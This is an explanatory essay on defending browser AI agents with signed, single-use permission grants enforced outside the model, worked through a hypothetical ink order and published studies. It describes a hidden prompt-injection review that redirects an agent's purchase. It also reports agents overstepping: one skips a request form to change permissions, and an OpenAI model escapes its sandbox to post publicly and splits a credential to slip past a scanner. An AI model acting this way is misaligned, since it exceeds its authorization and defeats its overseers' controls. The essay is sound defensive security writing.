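# Signed, single-use permission grants for AI agents in a web browser

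## Why a signed-in browser gives an agent too much authority

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser, often one signed in to someone's accounts. A permission grant is a signed record that allows such an agent one stated kind of action within stated limits. A person approves the grant on a screen the model cannot operate, and software outside the model then checks the agent's actions against it. The parts of this design exist in separate systems, but no adopted standard joins them, so people cannot install it today.

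In a hypothetical example, Ana wants to reorder printer ink from shop.example. The ink costs $42 and delivery costs $6, and checkout sends her to pay.example to pay. She asks an agent to use the browser profile on her laptop, which stores her cookies and settings, to place one order from her personal account. The order must be placed within 15 minutes and cost at most $50 including delivery. Her office account at the same shop is also signed in.

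### The agent loop and the session cookie

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which a browser agent works. The software captures the current tab, typically as a screenshot and a copy of the page's structure, and passes these to the model. The model picks an action from a fixed list, such as click, scroll or navigate, and fills in the details, such as which button to click. The software executes the action in the browser, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. Ana's order might take a dozen turns to search for the product, open its page, read it, add the item to the basket and check out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in the company's browser as acting "just as you would", with the same context and data.

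The shop recognises Ana by a session cookie. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a draft of the technical specification, gives the example of a server that sends the browser a string named SID, with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The browser returns that string with each later request to the server, which uses it to look up the session. The string doesn't record whether a person or a program clicked a button, so when the agent clicks "Place order", the shop receives the same request it would have received from Ana.

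A signed-in browser gives an agent ambient authority, which is power that a program has merely because of where it runs. Bingler and colleagues call cookies a form of it. They say the danger arises because the address in a request designates what to act on, while the cookie separately supplies the authorization. The browser may attach the cookie even when someone other than the user chose the address.

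Ana wanted the agent to make one purchase of ink. Once it runs in her browser profile, it also has access to her order history, her saved addresses, the office account, and whatever else she is signed in to, perhaps her mail and her bank. Eli's *Browser access is not one permission*, a post for a company that sells controlled browser access, lists what the same arrangement allows in an office: reading customer data, issuing refunds, cancelling subscriptions, publishing pages, changing ad budgets and altering admin settings. The company has a product to promote, but the list describes accurately enough what a signed-in person can do, and the agent can do all of it too.

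An agent with too much authority can do harm even without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to. This is one practitioner's anecdote, so we can't tell from it how often such things happen. But it shows that an agent that can reach more than its task needs may overstep even when everyone involved means well.

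### Prompt injection

The larger worry is prompt injection, which is text that a stranger puts in a page or document and the model mistakes for instructions. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause formally. At step *t* the model works from a history *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, where *x* is the person's request, each *o* is a page the agent has observed and each *a* is an action it has taken. The next action, *a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ), depends on the whole history. Ana's request and a stranger's product review therefore reach the model in the same history, and the agent has no reliable way to treat the first as an instruction and the second only as information.

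Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix does not carry over to language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands. OpenAI has similarly written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

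Suppose someone posts a review on the ink's product page. The reviewer adds, in type too pale for a person to notice, that the cartridge has been discontinued and that assistants must change the account's delivery address to that of a "regional depot" and then order the ten-pack instead. The reviewer has no password and no access to Ana's laptop, and the shop is honest. If the model follows the text, the agent changes the address and buys the ten-pack, and the browser sends Ana's cookie with each request.

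Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind in a working replica of an online shop, planting text only where ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. They ran each of two browser agents with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. Attacks worked much more often when the attacker's goal was close to the shopper's. Text that steered the agent towards another product in the same category succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other, compared with 31% and 28% for a product from a different category. Attacks aimed at the shopper materially disrupted the original task in fewer than one in five runs, so a victim could easily see a completed order and suspect nothing.

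Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist attacks better. But an agent that navigates better will also encounter more attacks, which could offset some of that gain. When the researchers started one of the agents directly at the planted text instead of at the shop's front page, the success rate of an induced purchase rose from 71% to 97%. In some of the runs from the front page, the agent had failed before it reached the planted text.

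### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this structure a confused deputy long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

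Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject every file in the directory, but some customers might have legitimate business there. The engineers did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources with no means of keeping them apart. A deputy is confused in this sense when one party supplies the authority, another names the target, and nothing checks that the two belong together.

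Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, applies the analysis to browser agents, which act with the authority of the user's session on a target taken from the page. In Ana's case, the agent uses her power to change an address, but the reviewer chooses the address. Websites already block forged requests from other sites by tying each request to their own genuine form. Hossen points out that this does not help, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it. This deputy is also harder to fix than a compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to prioritize deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do, over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

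### Permissions that a program holds

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a permission that identifies one object and lets the program holding it perform stated operations on that object. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT defined a hypothetical supervisor program for computers that ran many people's work at once. In their design, each computation carried a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A computation could access only the objects on its list, regardless of who had started the computation.

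Capabilities prevent that form of the Tymshare accident. The compiler holds one capability for its statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give, and typing the file's name does not make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that capability systems differ fundamentally from access control, in which the system decides whether to allow a request by looking up who made it.

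A permission grant applies this idea in the browser by stating the action and authorizing it in one record. But Ana's cookie keeps all its power, since the shop still relies on it, and the grant only restricts what the agent can do with that cookie. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities on top of older mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. For Ana, the disadvantage is that the agent regains her full authority if it finds any route to the shop that avoids the check. Every route must therefore pass through the check, a requirement engineers call complete mediation.

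### Ana's order, step by step

A digital signature and a nonce make the grant hard to forge or reuse. The signature is a string that a program computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. If someone changes $50 to $500, the check fails. An exact copy of the record would still pass, so the record also contains a nonce, a value used only once, which lets the checking software recognise a grant it has already accepted.

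Besides Ana and the model, there are four parties. The trusted interface is the screen or device on which she approves a grant, and neither the model nor a web page can operate or imitate it. The issuer holds the signing key and creates the grant after she approves it. The enforcement point is software outside the model that checks each action against the grant and blocks any that don't match. It can be in the browser, where Meng and colleagues' CELLMATE intercepts outgoing requests, or at the service, where Hossen put a similar check. The fourth party is the website. In the version below, the enforcement point is in the browser, and the shop doesn't need to know that grants exist.

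1. Ana types her request. The model has no influence over what she writes, only over how it interprets it.
2. The model turns the request into proposed limits: one order, from the personal account, at shop.example and pay.example, for at most $50, within 15 minutes. It controls this proposal completely. If it has already read a hostile page, the proposal may name the office account or a limit of $500.
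3. The trusted interface displays the proposed limits, and Ana approves, corrects or refuses them. The model cannot press the button or redraw the screen. It can still put a bad proposal in front of a person in a hurry.
4. The issuer adds a nonce and an expiry time, signs the record and gives it to the enforcement point. Without the key, the model can neither write a grant of its own nor widen this one.
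5. The model shops. It reads listings and reviews, picks a cartridge and fills the basket. Its influence is greatest at this stage, and so is that of anyone who can write on those pages. The enforcement point keeps the agent to the listed sites and blocks a change to the saved address, which the grant does not cover.
6. The model clicks "Place order". The enforcement point holds the request back and compares it with the grant: signature, time, nonce, account, browser, site, and a total of $48 against the limit of $50. The model chose what to request, but it cannot argue its way past the comparison, because the enforcement point compares values and does not weigh reasons.
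7. The enforcement point marks the nonce as used and releases the request. The shop receives it with Ana's cookie, and pay.example takes the payment. If the model tries to order again, the enforcement point refuses, although her session is still open and the 15 minutes have not run out.
8. The model reports the result to Ana. It can report falsely, for instance that the order failed and that it needs a new grant, so she does better to look at the shop's own confirmation before approving another.

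Vuppala's article describes a similar sequence for an employee who wants to view a dashboard. It emphasizes the third step, because the record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button.

### The security aim

The design should keep the agent's effects within the grant even if an attacker has fully deceived the model. An effect is a change the agent causes outside itself, such as placing an order, altering an address or sending a message. Let *G* be the set of outcomes the grant permits, *m* any sequence of outputs the model could produce, including one an attacker dictated word for word, and *E*(*m*) the resulting effects. The design succeeds if *E*(*m*) lies within *G* for every *m*. For Ana, this means at most one completed order, from her personal account, in her laptop's browser profile, through the two listed sites, for no more than $50 and within the 15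 minutes. This depends on the trusted interface, the issuer and the enforcement point working correctly and on the agent having no way around them, but not on how the model behaves.

In Hossen's experiment, a two-sentence note on a web page led agents to approve a stranger's access to an account, or to register an outside address to receive its billing events, in all 73 attack runs without a defence. Hossen then had the service compare each request with what the person's task had authorized, which was fixed before the agent started. The agents were still deceived and sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused every one. It also allowed the action in all 73 control runs where the task did ask for it. The trials used a purpose-built server with two kinds of action, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would do as well on the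 open web.

Such a boundary limits damage but does not make the model's choices right. Meng and colleagues explicitly exclude the second task from their system, CELLMATE, which checks whether a policy permits a request but does not track whether untrusted text caused it. Ana's $50 limit would block the ten-pack in the planted review. It would not block a rival's inferior cartridge at $44, which comes to exactly $50 with delivery, if a review persuaded the model to buy it. Wang and colleagues found this kind of attack, which steers an agent to a similar product, highly effective. Ana could close this gap by having the grant name the exact cartridge, which is easy for a reorder because she knows which one she needs. If she had asked the agent to find her a good cheap printer, naming the product in advance would mean doing most of the errand herself.

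## Why a rule in the prompt is weaker than an enforced check

Ana could end her request for ink with "never spend more than $50". This is a prompt-level rule, a restriction given to the model as text that holds only if the model follows it. Models often follow such rules, and writing one takes a few seconds. A permission grant enforces the same limit in software outside the model, but that software takes far more work to build.

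### A spending limit as text

The agent reads Ana's limit in the same history as the rest of her request and the pages it visits, and either can outweigh the limit. Suppose the shop has raised the price of the cartridge to $47, so the order comes to $53 with delivery, which is over her $50 limit. A model trained to complete tasks may conclude that Ana meant the price before delivery, or that she would rather pay $3 extra than run out of ink. The checkout page may include a prompt to add a second item to reach a minimum order. An attacker may plant a review claiming that the account holder has raised the limit to $200. The model also has to work out the total itself, so it can break the limit by misreading the delivery charge.

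Whatever the cause, the model outputs a click on "Place order" and the software carries it out. No part of the agent loop compares $53 with $50. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a formal treatment of such controls, describes prompting as shifting the probabilities of the paths an agent might take: "Prompting makes costly paths less likely; it does not remove them."

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the alternative as a formula. Let *h* be the history, *A*(*h*) the set of actions open to the agent, and *G*(*h*, *a*) a check that returns 1 to allow action *a* and 0 to block it. The agent can perform only the actions in {*a* ∈ *A*(*h*) : *G*(*h*, *a*) = 1}. A prompt changes how likely the model is to pick each action in *A*(*h*), while the check removes actions from the set. In Ana's case, *G* reads the order total and returns 0 for anything above $50, whether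 the model failed to apply the limit, misread the price or produced a clever argument for an exception.

The check has to run whether or not the model calls it. Ana could give the agent a budget calculator and tell it to use the calculator before paying, but that instruction is still a prompt-level rule because the model can skip the calculator. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls this voluntary compliance and uses "enforced" only for a check that every proposed action must pass through.

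### The same rule as text and as code

Zhao and colleagues also measured the difference. In their system, a language model uses logs of an agent's failures and successes to work out rules that would have prevented the failures. The system can put a rule in the prompt as a written lesson or compile it into a guard that blocks the offending action. They tested both forms with the model DeepSeek-V4-flash on 100 episodes of WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 60 episodes of ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. In some ScienceWorld tasks, for example, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, and the wrong order can end the episode at once.

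| Episodes with at least one violation | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 40% | 70% |
| Rule in the prompt | 39% | 70% |
| Rule as an executable guard | 1% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations with the same guard that did the blocking, so the near-zero figure in the last row mostly confirms that the guard worked as designed. The first two rows are more informative, because they show that giving the model a correct rule made almost no difference. Agents in all three conditions could also write themselves lessons as they worked, so even those in the first row, which lacked the added rule, had some guidance. The WebShop rules mainly concerned wasted repetition, such as choosing an option the agent had already chosen, and a model may follow a spending limit more reliably than advice about efficiency.

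Reminding the agent of a rule it had just broken helped much more in WebShop than in ScienceWorld. When a guard blocked an action, the software inserted the exact rule into the next prompt and gave the agent two more tries. The agent corrected itself in 52 of 59 cases in WebShop, but in only 60 of 171 in ScienceWorld, even though the rule was in the prompt.

Stronger models break written rules too. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under hundreds of lines of written policy. They translated the policy into logical rules and built a monitor that checked each action against them before it took effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with the full policy in the prompt.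 The monitor still blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task, and in 72 of the 342 for retail. Some blocks may reflect an over-strict translation of the policy, so the counts are an upper estimate of how often the models broke it.

The same researchers told a model in the prompt not to leak confidential information, then had it read a planted document that presented the leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit. The model sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the monitor running, the attack failed in all five trials under each of three policies. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how an attacker can defeat a rule in the prompt by supplying a reason why it does not apply.

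*SOCpilot* (2026) tested language models that proposed responses to 200 security incidents. Adding the organisation's policy to the prompt did not consistently improve compliance across providers. A deterministic check run afterwards changed 56% of the proposed plans and removed 466 actions that required human approval, without reducing how much of its task any plan covered.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

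Ana gives her limit at the start of the errand, and the agent first needs it at checkout, perhaps a dozen turns later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models still follow rules after that many turns. Twelve models worked through a scripted conversation about a faulty web application. In the second turn, they read a file with eight rules. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Between the 5th and 25th turns, the models had to write a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against all eight rules. The study included 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, conversation length and condition.

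The clearest result comes from Mistral Large 3, which followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so checking only for that number would not have revealed the failures.

However, the title overstates the findings. Gamage recorded results for each rule for only four of the twelve models, and most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other prohibitions almost always stayed at or above 90%. Models sometimes failed to follow requirements too. Qwen 3.5 added a required closing tag to fewer than half of its reports at every length. Gemma 4 31B broke a prohibition in only 2 of 363 trials. A long conversation can therefore make a model less likely to follow a prohibition, but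 the effect depends on the model and the rule.

All eight rules concern style, and Gamage says that nobody has yet tested whether security rules fade at the same rate. But one proposed explanation would apply to a spending limit. A model that writes the incident number in each response leaves itself examples to copy, while avoiding bullet points leaves none. An agent that has not overspent for eleven turns has likewise left nothing in the history to remind it of the limit. Gamage favours another explanation, that the growing text draws the model's attention away from the rule. Failures did increase with the amount of text, and the number of turns had no separate effect. But when Gamage replaced added tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length in two models, at most 38% of their effect remained, so the content of the text also matters.

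OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them specifically to remember improved their behaviour. The $50 limit in a grant needs no such training, because the enforcement point reads it from the record at every check.

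### One per cent, a hundred times

Small failure rates add up over many actions. Suppose a model follows a rule in 99% of the actions to which it applies, and that each action is independent. The probability that it follows the rule through *n* actions is then 0.99ⁿ. This is about 89% for 12 actions, falls below 50% at 69 actions, and is about 37% for 100. To complete 100 actions without a violation in 90% of runs, the model would need to follow the rule about 99.9% of the time.

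Ana's errand includes only one or two actions that spend money, so the calculation fits an assistant that shops all day better than her single order. It also assumes that actions are independent, but each action of a real agent depends on the history that produced the one before it. A model that has left delivery out of the limit once will probably do so again at the next checkout, and a planted instruction stays in the history after the model has read it.

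Without independence, we can infer very little about whole runs from an average compliance rate of 99%. Over many runs of 100 actions, that rate averages one violation per run. If every run contains exactly one violation, no run is clean. If all the violations fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs are clean and the rest break the rule at every step. The 37% figure, which assumes independence, lies between these extremes.

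*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a customer-service experiment in which the small model gpt-4o-mini attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and succeeded in 29.6% of trials. If every task had been equally hard and every trial independent, it would have succeeded all five times on about 0.2% of tasks (0.296⁵), but it did so on 8%. The model handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly, so retrying after a failure may just produce the same failure. These results are for whole tasks, but the same lesson applies to single actions.

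Averages are even less useful when there is an attacker. Ordinary shopping may almost never turn up a page that makes the model ignore its limit, but a stranger who finds wording that works can put it on every product page. The 99% measured on ordinary pages is then irrelevant to Ana's risk.

Errors in a check cluster even more, because a faulty check fails the same way every time. But engineers can reproduce the error and fix it once for all later runs.

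### Routes the check doesn't see

An enforced check helps only if the action passes through it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several places to put such a check. The researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as a rule that the agent must run the tests before it saves a change to the project's history. For each rule they produced five recordings of an agent at work, 190 in all. The agent obeyed the rule in two of the five. In the other three it broke the rule, once openly, once through a script it had written earlier, and once through a harmless-looking file that contained the forbidden step. The researchers replayed each recording, let the agent continue for up to five steps, and had a language model judge whether it complied in the end.

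| Check | Violations put right (of 114) | Legitimate work left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Tracking of data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| Operating system, refusal without a reason | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| Operating system, refusal with a reason | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

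The first three checks examine an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to run a command or open a file. When the agent broke a rule openly, they did about as well as the operating-system check. When the violation was hidden, their scores fell almost to zero, because the tool call contained only an instruction to run a script and the forbidden act happened inside the script. The operating-system check covers every program start and file change, whatever triggered it. Pattern matching is deterministic, but that did not help it catch acts that were absent from the tool calls, and overall it did slightly worse than a language model's judgement.

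Checks enforced by the operating system also miss some unsafe actions. Zheng and colleagues tested their system, ActPlane, on 361 workplace tasks that invite unsafe behaviour. Agents without it behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service, such as an upload or an edit to a database.

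An online purchase also happens inside a separate service. To the operating system on Ana's laptop, reading a product page and placing an order are both encrypted traffic to shop.example. Her check has to run where it can distinguish them, such as the point where the browser sends web requests. Even there, a check that looked only for the "Place order" button would miss a "Buy again" link in her order history or a subscription that bills her next month.

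OpenAI's account of its long-running model includes a case in which a text rule and an enforced restriction both failed. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions are to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It made this mistake without anyone trying to deceive it. Ana's agent might make a similar one if the checkout page contained an instruction to add another item.

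OpenAI had also placed the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access. The model searched for an hour, found a vulnerability and made the submission. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

The sandbox did hold against models that gave up sooner. The more persistent an agent is, the more complete a check has to be, because blocking one route can lead the agent to look for another. In a second case from the same account, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. The scanner checked for a piece of text, but what mattered was the access that text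 would give. A check on Ana's order should likewise examine the payment itself, not the wording of the agent's command.

### Refusals that help the agent finish

In their airline tests, Reddy and colleagues found that blocking actions with a check left fewer tasks unfinished. The booking software in those tests accepts any well-formed command, including one to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. It returns no error, and the agent may then report success. Such silent violations made up 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini. An online shop doesn't enforce Ana's budget either, and will accept an order for $500 of ink as well as one for $42.

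The researchers added four gates, small programs that checked each proposed change against the booking records and one policy rule. If a gate blocked a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Success rose from 74 to 105 of 250 trials (29.6% to 42.0%). A repetition with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The larger model GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the margin of error for the gain extends almost to zero. The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation spoiled the final state of the records, and blocking it gave the agent another chance to do the task properly.

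Most of the gain came from the gate that checked whether a ticket qualified for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time. The gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. A gate enforces its rule strictly even when the rule is wrong, so someone has to check each gate against real cases. The researchers set their gates to let an action through if the gate crashed. That suits an experiment on task success, but a spending limit should refuse the action if its gate crashes.

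Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well, and for some failures it might have. It is unlikely to have helped in a task where the customer lied to get a cancellation, because the model was already applying the rule, but to false information. With the gates, which read the booking record, the agent handled that task correctly in all 16 trials. Without them, it did so in at most 1 of 16.

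Agents comply more often when a check explains its refusal. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the two operating-system checks detected about the same share of violations, 75% without a reason and 77% with one. The agent went on to comply in 31% of the detected cases when it received only a generic error, and in 98% when the message named the rule and a way to satisfy it. The score measures whether the agent eventually complied, so a refusal without a reason may have prevented harm in some of the cases that count as failures.

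Ending the run is usually a poor response to a rule violation. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on multi-step procedures, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Blocking a wrong step with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven models, even though the software let the same step through if the agent insisted. Terminating the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of the seven. In Ana's case, the enforcement point should therefore reply that the total is $53, the limit is $50, and the agent may look for a cheaper cartridge or ask her. Unlike the software in that experiment, it should give the same reply if the agent resends the order.

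### What a prompt rule does better

Many instructions contain nothing a program can check. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects and classed 17% as purely semantic, meaning that they concern reasoning, communication or style, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes". Of the rules whose effects appear in files or commands, 74% depended on something outside their text, such as which command a project uses to run its tests. Ana's request also depends on context and judgement. "The ink I usually buy" refers to her order history, and "don't order it if the reviews say it leaks" requires interpreting the reviews. A spending check can't apply either instruction, but a model can make a reasonable attempt.

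Prompt text also reduces the number of bad actions that reach the check. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. They ran 949 attacks in each of five rounds. Repeating the user's original request after each batch of tool results reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.0% to 83.7%. This measure is well worth using because it takes only a few lines of text and improves the agent's work, but a 14.1% attack success rate is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

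Repeating the request still helped once the monitor was running. With the monitor alone, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 1.7% of runs, including some where the monitor had blocked the attempt. Adding the repeated request lowered that rate to 0.9% and raised the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task from 49.4% to 63.8%. The agent presumably strayed from the task less often and so lost less time to refusals.

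With the repeated request in place, Palumbo and colleagues' monitor reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The monitor had to decide for many kinds of task whether the user had really asked for an action and where its details came from, and it evidently refused a good deal of legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues' gates, which raised task success, each compared a proposed change with a stored fact. A $50 limit is much closer to that kind of check.

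Adding a written rule to the prompt may also hurt performance. In ScienceWorld, all three models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored lower with the rule than without it. The drop was negligible for DeepSeek-V4-flash, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 45.7 to 40.6. With only 60 episodes per model, these drops may be due to chance, but a long list of warnings gives the model more to read and more to misapply.

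### Dividing Ana's instructions

A limit belongs in the grant if breaking it would do real harm and software can check it using data that the model doesn't control. Purposes, preferences and advice on what to do when something goes wrong belong in the prompt. The prompt should also include the grant's limits, so that the agent doesn't fill a $70 basket that the enforcement point will reject.

| What Ana wants | In the grant | In the prompt |
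|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $50 with delivery | Refuse an order above $50 | State the limit and that it includes delivery |
| Use the personal account | Refuse an order from any other account | Say which account to select |
| Order once | Refuse a second order | Tell the agent to stop after the confirmation |
| Buy ink that fits the printer | Name the exact product, if Ana knows it | Name the printer and ask for a compatibility check |
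| Avoid ink with reports of leaks | Nothing to compare | Ask the agent to read the reviews |
| Ask before choosing a substitute | Refuse a different product, if the grant names one | Tell the agent to ask |

Ana still depends on the model for the preferences in the bottom half of the table. If the agent ignores the reports of leaks, she may get bad ink, but she will lose no more than $50. If a preference matters a lot to her, she can turn it into a condition that can be written into the grant, as she does with the exact cartridge, or she can check the basket herself before the order goes out.

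The two versions of a limit may not match if someone writes them separately. Elkoussy and Perez avoid a similar problem by using one specification to score agents, block their actions and train them. The trusted interface could avoid the mismatch for Ana by generating the sentence in the prompt from the limits she has just approved.

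## Writing and signing the grant

After Ana approves the limits, the issuer writes them in a form that software can compare with an action. The record below is in JSON, a text format made of named fields. It assumes Ana approves at 14:00, and its three long strings are made up.

```json
{
  "issuer": "ana-laptop-issuer",
  "account": "shop.example/personal",
  "browser_key": "Vb3xQ9m2Lr7TgYk1ZpWc8NdHs5Ju0FaEoXi6RvMtKwA",
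  "sites": [
    {"scheme": "https", "host": "shop.example", "port": 443, "rights": ["read", "act"]},
    {"scheme": "https", "host": "pay.example", "port": 443, "rights": ["read", "act"]}
  ],
  "effect": "purchase",
  "limit": {"currency": "USD", "max_total": "50.00"},
  "uses": 1,
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z",
  "nonce": "p8Rk3VzN5cTfY0hLq2MxJg",
  "approved_text": "c4Hq0ZtB8wEn6LyPf2RjKs9UvXa3GmDo7IiTe1NbWrQ"
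}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `issuer` | The component that created the grant |
| `account` | Ana's personal account at the shop, which excludes her office account |
| `browser_key` | Fingerprint of a key that stays in her laptop's browser profile, so that a copied grant is useless elsewhere |
| `sites` | The two allowed origins, and whether the agent may only read there or also act |
| `effect` | A purchase, which does not include changing an address or starting a subscription |
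| `limit` | The highest order total, including delivery |
| `uses` | One completed order |
| `expires` | 15 minutes after Ana's approval |
| `nonce` | A random value that appears in no other grant |
| `approved_text` | A digest of the words Ana saw when she approved |

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, here using the SHA-256 function. Changing one word changes the digest. If Ana later disputes the order, the digest can show which wording she approved. It doesn't prove that the wording matched the other fields, because a faulty screen could display $50 while the record contained 500. The trusted interface must therefore generate its text from the record.

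Firma's *Capabilities*, the documentation for a system that checks agents' outgoing traffic, gives a comparable record. The record has eight fields, including the agent, the session, the permitted classes of action, an address pattern and an expiry time one hour after issue. It has no field for an amount or a number of uses, so those limits have to come from a separate policy. The example's address pattern, `wttr.in*`, would also match wttr.in.attacker.example if read literally. That host belongs to someone else, which is a good reason for Ana's grant to list whole origins.

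### From record to signature

A signature covers exact bytes, but JSON can represent the same record in more than one way. Swapping two fields or adding a space changes the bytes but not the meaning. If the enforcement point rebuilds the record with different bytes from those the issuer signed, a genuine grant fails the signature check.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) describes two ways to make sure the issuer and receiver use the same bytes. Both sides can convert the record to a canonical form, with no spaces between elements, sorted field names and one way to write each number. Or the issuer can encode the finished record in a plain alphabet called base64url and sign that string. The canonical form keeps the record readable after signing, but the receiver has to parse the data, which an attacker may have written, before it can verify the signature.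 The encoded string suits Ana's grant better because the enforcement point can verify it exactly as it arrived.

Signing and checking then take seven steps:

1. The issuer writes the record once and encodes it as a string of bytes, *B*.
2. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *L* ‖ *B*). Here *sk* is its secret key, ‖ joins two strings, and *L* is a fixed label such as "browser-grant-v1". The label prevents a signature that the same key made on some other kind of record from passing as a grant.
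3. The issuer sends *B* and *s* to the enforcement point, and nothing on the way reformats *B*.
4. The enforcement point computes Verify(*pk*, *L* ‖ *B*, *s*) with the issuer's public key *pk*, which it already holds. If the result is false, it discards the grant unread.
5. It parses *B* once, and every later check uses the result of that parse.
6. It refuses the grant if a field is missing, appears twice or is not on its list of known fields.
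7. It compares the values with the clock, its store of used nonces and the action the agent has requested.

In step 4, the enforcement point has to decide for itself which signature algorithm to use. JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), the most common format for signed records on the web, specify the algorithm in their header, so an attacker who writes the header could specify a weak algorithm or none. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) requires the verifier to take the algorithm from its own registry of trusted issuers. It is an Internet-Draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it is a proposal and not a standard, and it expires in January 2027. Firma avoids the choice by using a token format that permits only one algorithm, a public-key scheme called Ed25519.

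The single parse in step 5 matters because two parsers can read the same signed text differently. ruby-saml, a library that lets a website accept sign-ins vouched for by another service, used two parsers that could build entirely different structures from the same input, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025). An attacker could arrange a document so that the signature check found the genuine part while the login code read a forged name. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that one valid signature from an organisation's key was enough to log in as any of its users. JSON carries a similar risk if `max_total` appears twice, because some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so Coetzee requires software to reject duplicates.

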